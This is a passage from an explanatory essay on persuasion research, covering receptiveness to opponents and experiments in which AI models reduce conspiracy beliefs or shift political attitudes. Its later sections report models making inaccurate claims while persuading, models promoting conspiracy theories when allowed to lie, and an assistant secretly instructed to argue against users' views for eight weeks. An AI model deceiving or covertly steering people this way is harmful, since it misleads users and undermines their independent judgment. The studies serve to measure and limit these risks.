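Believing that opponents are emotional may contribute to the problem. Teeny and Petty (2022), in *Attributions of Emotion and Reduced Attitude Openness Prevent People from Engaging Others*, found that people think their opponents' views are based more on emotion and less on thought than their own side's views. People infer that their opponents are unlikely to hear them out, which makes them less willing to talk.

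Listening to opponents can also damage a person's reputation. Columbia Business School describes 16 studies by Mohamed Hussein and a co-researcher, with more than 9,000 respondents. People who were receptive to political opponents, even just by reading their articles, lost standing regardless of the ideas in them. They lost less if the opponent was an unusual member of the other party or if respondents knew something about the opponent's personal life. Someone may therefore enjoy a receptive conversation with an opponent and still not want friends to hear about it.

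### Whether patient debate has been tried

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, that people give up on rational debate without having tried it. Borrowing a line from G. K. Chesterton, Alexander says that it "has been found difficult and left untried". Posting an article and demanding that opponents read it does not count, and neither does shouting at them at a rally. A real debate has to meet five conditions:

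- Two people with opposing views talk to each other.
- Both want to be there and hope to get something out of it.
- They respect each other and accept that they may be wrong.
- No audience is keeping score.
- They agree on the question and stick to it.

Even then, Alexander does not expect a conversation to convert anyone in an hour. His own views have changed in small steps, and he compares the process to psychotherapy. A patient who is sure that everyone hates her will not give up the belief just because her therapist contradicts her. Instead, patient and therapist may agree on a test, such as predicting what her boyfriend will say if she asks him. After months of such work, she may begin to doubt the belief.

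Alexander thinks this effort is worthwhile because logic is an "asymmetric weapon" that works better for people who are right. Violence, rhetoric and moving stories are symmetric because both sides can use them equally well. If tobacco companies and health agencies both make good documentaries, the side with the better film-maker wins, whether or not smoking is harmful.

The research supports some of this. Teeny and Petty's results and Hussein's help explain why people seldom have such debates, but they don't show how rare such debates are. Alexander's own evidence is mainly a few bad examples he found online and readers' complaints that they had nowhere else to debate. He also quotes Trump supporters who said his essay against Trump had shifted some of their views or given them something to think about. They were readers of his blog who chose to comment, so their comments are weak evidence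 about Trump supporters in general.

Whether patient debate works depends on what it is supposed to change, and the studies measured different things:

| Kind of conversation or information | What changed |
|---|---|
| Deep canvassing in Miami | Prejudice, and support for a law once the survey defined "transgender" |
| Stories about unauthorised immigrants | Prejudice and support for policies |
| Arguments about them without stories | Nothing detectable |
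| Good listening, added to a story | Opinion of the canvasser, with no extra persuasion |
| Receptive language | Opinion of the other person and their side |
| ChangeMyView discussions | Posters' stated views on many subjects, with no comparison group |
| Learning that opponents are open-minded | Willingness to talk |

None of these studies tests a factual belief on its own, like the aunt's view about homicides. ChangeMyView comes closest to Alexander's conditions, and most posters there did not concede, though he would not expect a single discussion to convert them. Deep canvassing does not meet the conditions, because voters did not ask for the visit and canvassers were not there to have their own minds changed. The visits without stories do not meet them either, so their failure is weak evidence against patient debate.

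Deep canvassing is also a problem for Alexander's hopes, because its most effective part seems to be telling a story. An opponent of immigration could tell an equally moving one about the victim of an immigrant's crime. Canvassers in these experiments told stories for only one side, so the results cannot show whether stories work better for the side that is right. There is better evidence that arguments do, because strong evidence changed people's views more than weak evidence did in Kim's first experiment.

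A fair test would randomly assign pairs of opponents to several respectful debates on a factual question and compare their beliefs with those of people who did not debate. This test would take a lot of time, and Alexander concedes that debate changes minds only one person at a time. Fact-based dialogues with AI systems make it easier to respond to the individual reasons of thousands of people, though the AI system has no view of its own at stake.

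## Dialogues with AI systems

An AI system can respond at length to each person's own reasons without losing patience. Researchers can also add or remove features of the conversation while keeping conditions nearly the same for everyone. For example, they can instruct the model to give no evidence, or tell participants they are talking to a human expert.

Answering a person's own reasons matters because people hold the same belief on different grounds. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked believers what evidence had convinced them. Among them, 112 people wrote about the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. About 60% of their supporting claims came from only one person each, so a standard leaflet would have left most of the claims unanswered.

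Even a perfectly calm person would ignore a leaflet that didn't address their reasons. Suppose the aunt starts at even odds that gun laws work, and three reasons each double her odds, bringing her to 8 to 1, or 89%. A leaflet that rebuts a reason she never held should leave her at 89%. Someone who asks for her reasons and fully rebuts two of them should bring her down to 2 to 1, or 67%.

### Talking with conspiracy believers

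*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether tailored rebuttals work on conspiracy believers, who are thought to be immune to evidence. Popular theories hold that conspiracy beliefs satisfy psychological needs, such as the need for control or the need to feel unique, in which case facts should do little to change them.

The experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and instructed to argue against the theory. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an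 AI.

Belief fell by about 20% after conversations with the model that averaged eight minutes. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. When researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not measurably shrunk. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and one as misleading.

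The journal Science later issued an expression of concern about the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people and the drop in belief is still about 20%.

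People who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world changed their belief least, by about 6 points. This fits the idea that people protect beliefs that matter to them, but they may also know more arguments for those beliefs. People with little trust in AI or in institutions also changed their belief less than others, though distrust could explain this without any emotion.

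Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed it with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The conversations therefore show that believers respond to evidence, but not whether they respond as much as they should, because nobody knows how far an unbiased person with the same prior beliefs would have moved.

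### Taking away the evidence

The model was polite and attentive as well as well informed, so any of these qualities might have changed people's minds. *Just the facts* describes an experiment that separated them. Researchers had 1,297 people talk with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the conversation. In five of them, the researchers:

- told participants openly that the AI aimed to change their minds;
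- asked participants to debate the AI;
- had the model offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade;
- had the model keep its explanations short;
- had the model try to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

Only the last change removed the effect. If the groups were of similar size, each had at most about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a drop of a few points, but not one as large as in the original study.

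This result makes other explanations less likely. If participants had lowered their ratings to please the researchers, they should also have done so when the model argued without evidence, since the purpose of the conversation was just as obvious. The version without evidence should also have worked if participants had only needed a patient partner. Santoro and colleagues similarly found that good listening did not make canvassers more persuasive.

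Little and Nunnari found that asking people to defend a position can bias them, which makes the debate version informative. Here, the evidence still had an effect when people were asked to debate. It also had an effect when they were warned that the AI was trying to persuade them, even though such a warning gives people a reason to be on guard.

The researchers also rated the tactics the model used and found that only reasoning-based ones statistically accounted for the change in belief. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign tactics within a conversation. Participants who raised specific, answerable claims may have prompted more reasoning from the model and also been easier to persuade.

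### Losing an argument to a machine

Admitting a mistake to a machine may be less embarrassing than admitting it to a person. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. An AI model used facts to argue against each person's belief. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell in every version, with no significant differences between versions.

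Participants therefore did not need to think they were talking to a machine. But an unknown expert in a text window threatens a person's standing much less than a relative does. Participants also had no audience whose respect they could lose.

### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

Many conspiracy theories are not partisan. Someone who thinks the government is hiding aliens can change their mind without upsetting their party, so these experiments may have tested beliefs that people can give up with few social consequences. Researchers have since tested beliefs with stronger ties to a group.

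Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it. Others talked with the model about working from home, and a third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13 points compared with the conversation about work, a 16% decrease. It lowered belief by 9 points compared with the warning, so the warning accounted for about 4 of the 13 points and the evidence for the other 9.

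The effect was smaller among people who believed the most antisemitic theories and among those who liked Jews least. Among people who had the debunking conversation, average belief was 82 before it, 67 just after and 70 about a month later. Belief in the control group also fell over that month. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that 49% of the original effect remained.

The conversations had no detectable effect on how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7 points out of 100 compared with the control group. Correcting a belief can reduce the dislike that goes with it, at least briefly. A month later, a simple comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference in favourability.

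Beliefs about election fraud are tied to a political party. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by about 11 points, close to the average for all topics. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed such claims. Some had a conversation tailored to their information, others one tailored to their values. Both kinds of conversation reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Belief fell most among the strongest believers, though their ratings also had the most room to fall.

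Conversations can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories while feelings about an event are fresh. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought it was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Within days, 789 believers talked with an AI model about their theory, talked with it about something irrelevant, or read a fact sheet. Discussing the theory reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups combined. That is at most about half the effect in the second of the 2024 experiments, perhaps because little reliable evidence existed so soon after the shooting.

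None of these people had to give up their party. A Republican who stops believing that fraud decided the election can still vote Republican, which may make the facts easier to accept.

### Political attitudes

Evidence might matter less for opinions about policy, because they depend on values as well as facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in Britain and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation with an AI model that argued for one side.

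A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Even people who disagreed with the statement at the start moved by about 15 points on average, compared with about 9 for all participants, though they had more room to move.

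The researchers randomly assigned the model one of several strategies. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing and an imitation of deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. This does not show that canvassers should stop telling personal stories, because a chatbot has no personal experiences to share.

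Giving the model extra information about the person, mainly their initial opinion and in some versions details such as age and party, added less than half a point on average. The model could always respond to what the person typed, so this result may not contradict the idea that tailored arguments work better. Knowing what kind of person the aunt is may matter less than hearing her reasons.

Across the strategies, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, but their accuracy often fell. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use information and 78% when it used other strategies.

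Inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told the model Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that, in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with AI models changed which candidates people preferred. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but some of it was inaccurate, and the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

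### Newer models and expert humans

More recent models are also persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), compared four models in conversations with 6,157 people about immigration or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect on both issues, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. The gap between the most and least persuasive models was clear for the minimum wage, but could be due to chance for immigration.

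*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various groups of humans.

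The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. If each claim added 0.3 points, as the 2025 figures suggest, losing 25 claims should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points. It fell by only 4.2, so later claims probably add less than early ones. The restriction also made people feel less understood, but it lowered their opinion of the arguments almost twice as much.

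Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. They chose their own approach, so this is not a controlled comparison. The result differs from Kalla and Broockman's finding in door-to-door canvassing, where only the version with stories worked. Facts may work better when people type to a stranger than when they talk to one, and the subjects also differed.

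Changes in attitudes faded more than changes in conspiracy beliefs had. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of conversations with humans was too small to detect. The follow-up with conspiracy believers came after only two months, so the longer delay may explain some of the difference.

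### Party labels and the side people argue

A real political opponent usually both belongs to the other party and disagrees, so it is hard to tell which provokes people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having GPT-4.1 speak as a Democrat or a Republican and either agree or disagree with the participant. Each of the 1,983 American participants chose an issue that mattered to them.

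The comparison group talked with an AI that belonged to their own party and agreed with them. Compared with this group, people whose AI partner belonged to the other party but agreed with them felt about 4 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale. Those whose partner belonged to their own party but disagreed with them felt about 2 points cooler towards their own party. These changes in warmth were gone a month later. Participants' positions on the issue did not measurably change in any version.

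So people can come to feel better about their opponents without being persuaded. If only hostility kept the aunt from accepting an argument, a friendlier view of gun owners should make her more open to it. This experiment does not test that directly, because the participants who felt warmest toward their opponents had talked with a partner who agreed with them and gave them no argument to resist.

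In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to defend their own view or the opposite one, either in an essay or with a chatbot that took the other side. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay or those who argued against their own view with the chatbot.

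Defending a position may therefore do less harm when someone supplies the counterarguments. The essay groups had only 58 people in total, so the size of that difference is uncertain. For people defending their own view, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot treated the exchange as a debate or a collaborative discussion. The debate format did not provoke them into holding on to their opinion, though a debate is much milder than the insults in Velez and Liu's experiments.

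### Persuasion towards falsehood

A method that relies on evidence should work better for true claims than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, checked this by asking people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. In the first two of the experiments shown here, its instructions allowed it to lie. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100:

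| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. People rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. In the first experiment, though, large shifts were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

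Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two thirds. The remaining effect may have come partly from the few false claims the model still made and partly from true facts it selected to give a misleading picture. In a further experiment, the newer model GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories.

People also gave up their new false beliefs when they heard the truth. After the first two experiments, a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, and average belief fell below its starting level. Participants had been unsure to begin with, so they had little reason to defend either view.

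In light of these results, the earlier successes show that people respond to what looks like good evidence, though they often cannot tell whether it is good. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to people's sense that the partner had made things up. Alexander hoped that argument would favour the side that is right, but it does so only if someone checks the facts. A listener who cannot check them may be sensible to hold back from changing their mind, which could look like stubbornness.

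### Whether emotion still matters

Costello and colleagues suggest that conspiracy believers may not have heard good enough counterevidence, though they do not rule out some role for psychological needs. The experiment without counterevidence supports their suggestion. If emotion made people unable to use facts, adding facts to a conversation should not have made so much difference.

The researchers varied what the model did but not how angry or frightened the participants were, so the results don't show that emotion matters little. The conversations were usually civil and private, so nobody had to concede in front of friends. They may have worked partly because they lacked whatever makes people defensive in arguments with family.

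Facts can also persuade by arousing emotion. Learning that a small sum can help a sick child, for example, is both a reason to give and something to feel strongly about. In one of the experiments with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, and it raised more than the fundraisers. People also rated it higher for stirring their emotions, but they rated it higher on everything else too, so the ratings may only reflect that it had convinced them.

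Chatbots seem able to change people's attitudes even when people consider them biased. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some participants discuss a universal basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. These participants rated it far more biased than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. Yet their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a question about a monthly payment of $1,500. Few Americans have firm opinions on basic income, so the same chatbot might be less persuasive about guns.

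Few of these participants left once they had started. Only 1.8% dropped out of the first conspiracy experiment, and participants in the British experiments kept talking for an average of seven turns when two were enough to get paid. But participation was voluntary, so the people most upset by disagreement may never have signed up, and Costello and colleagues also screened out anyone who would not write a coherent answer.

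Outside such experiments, people may never discuss the disputed subject with an AI system. Velez and colleagues also gave people a general-purpose assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation. Four in ten of these people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The rest usually got a sentence or two in passing, not a reply to their own reasons.
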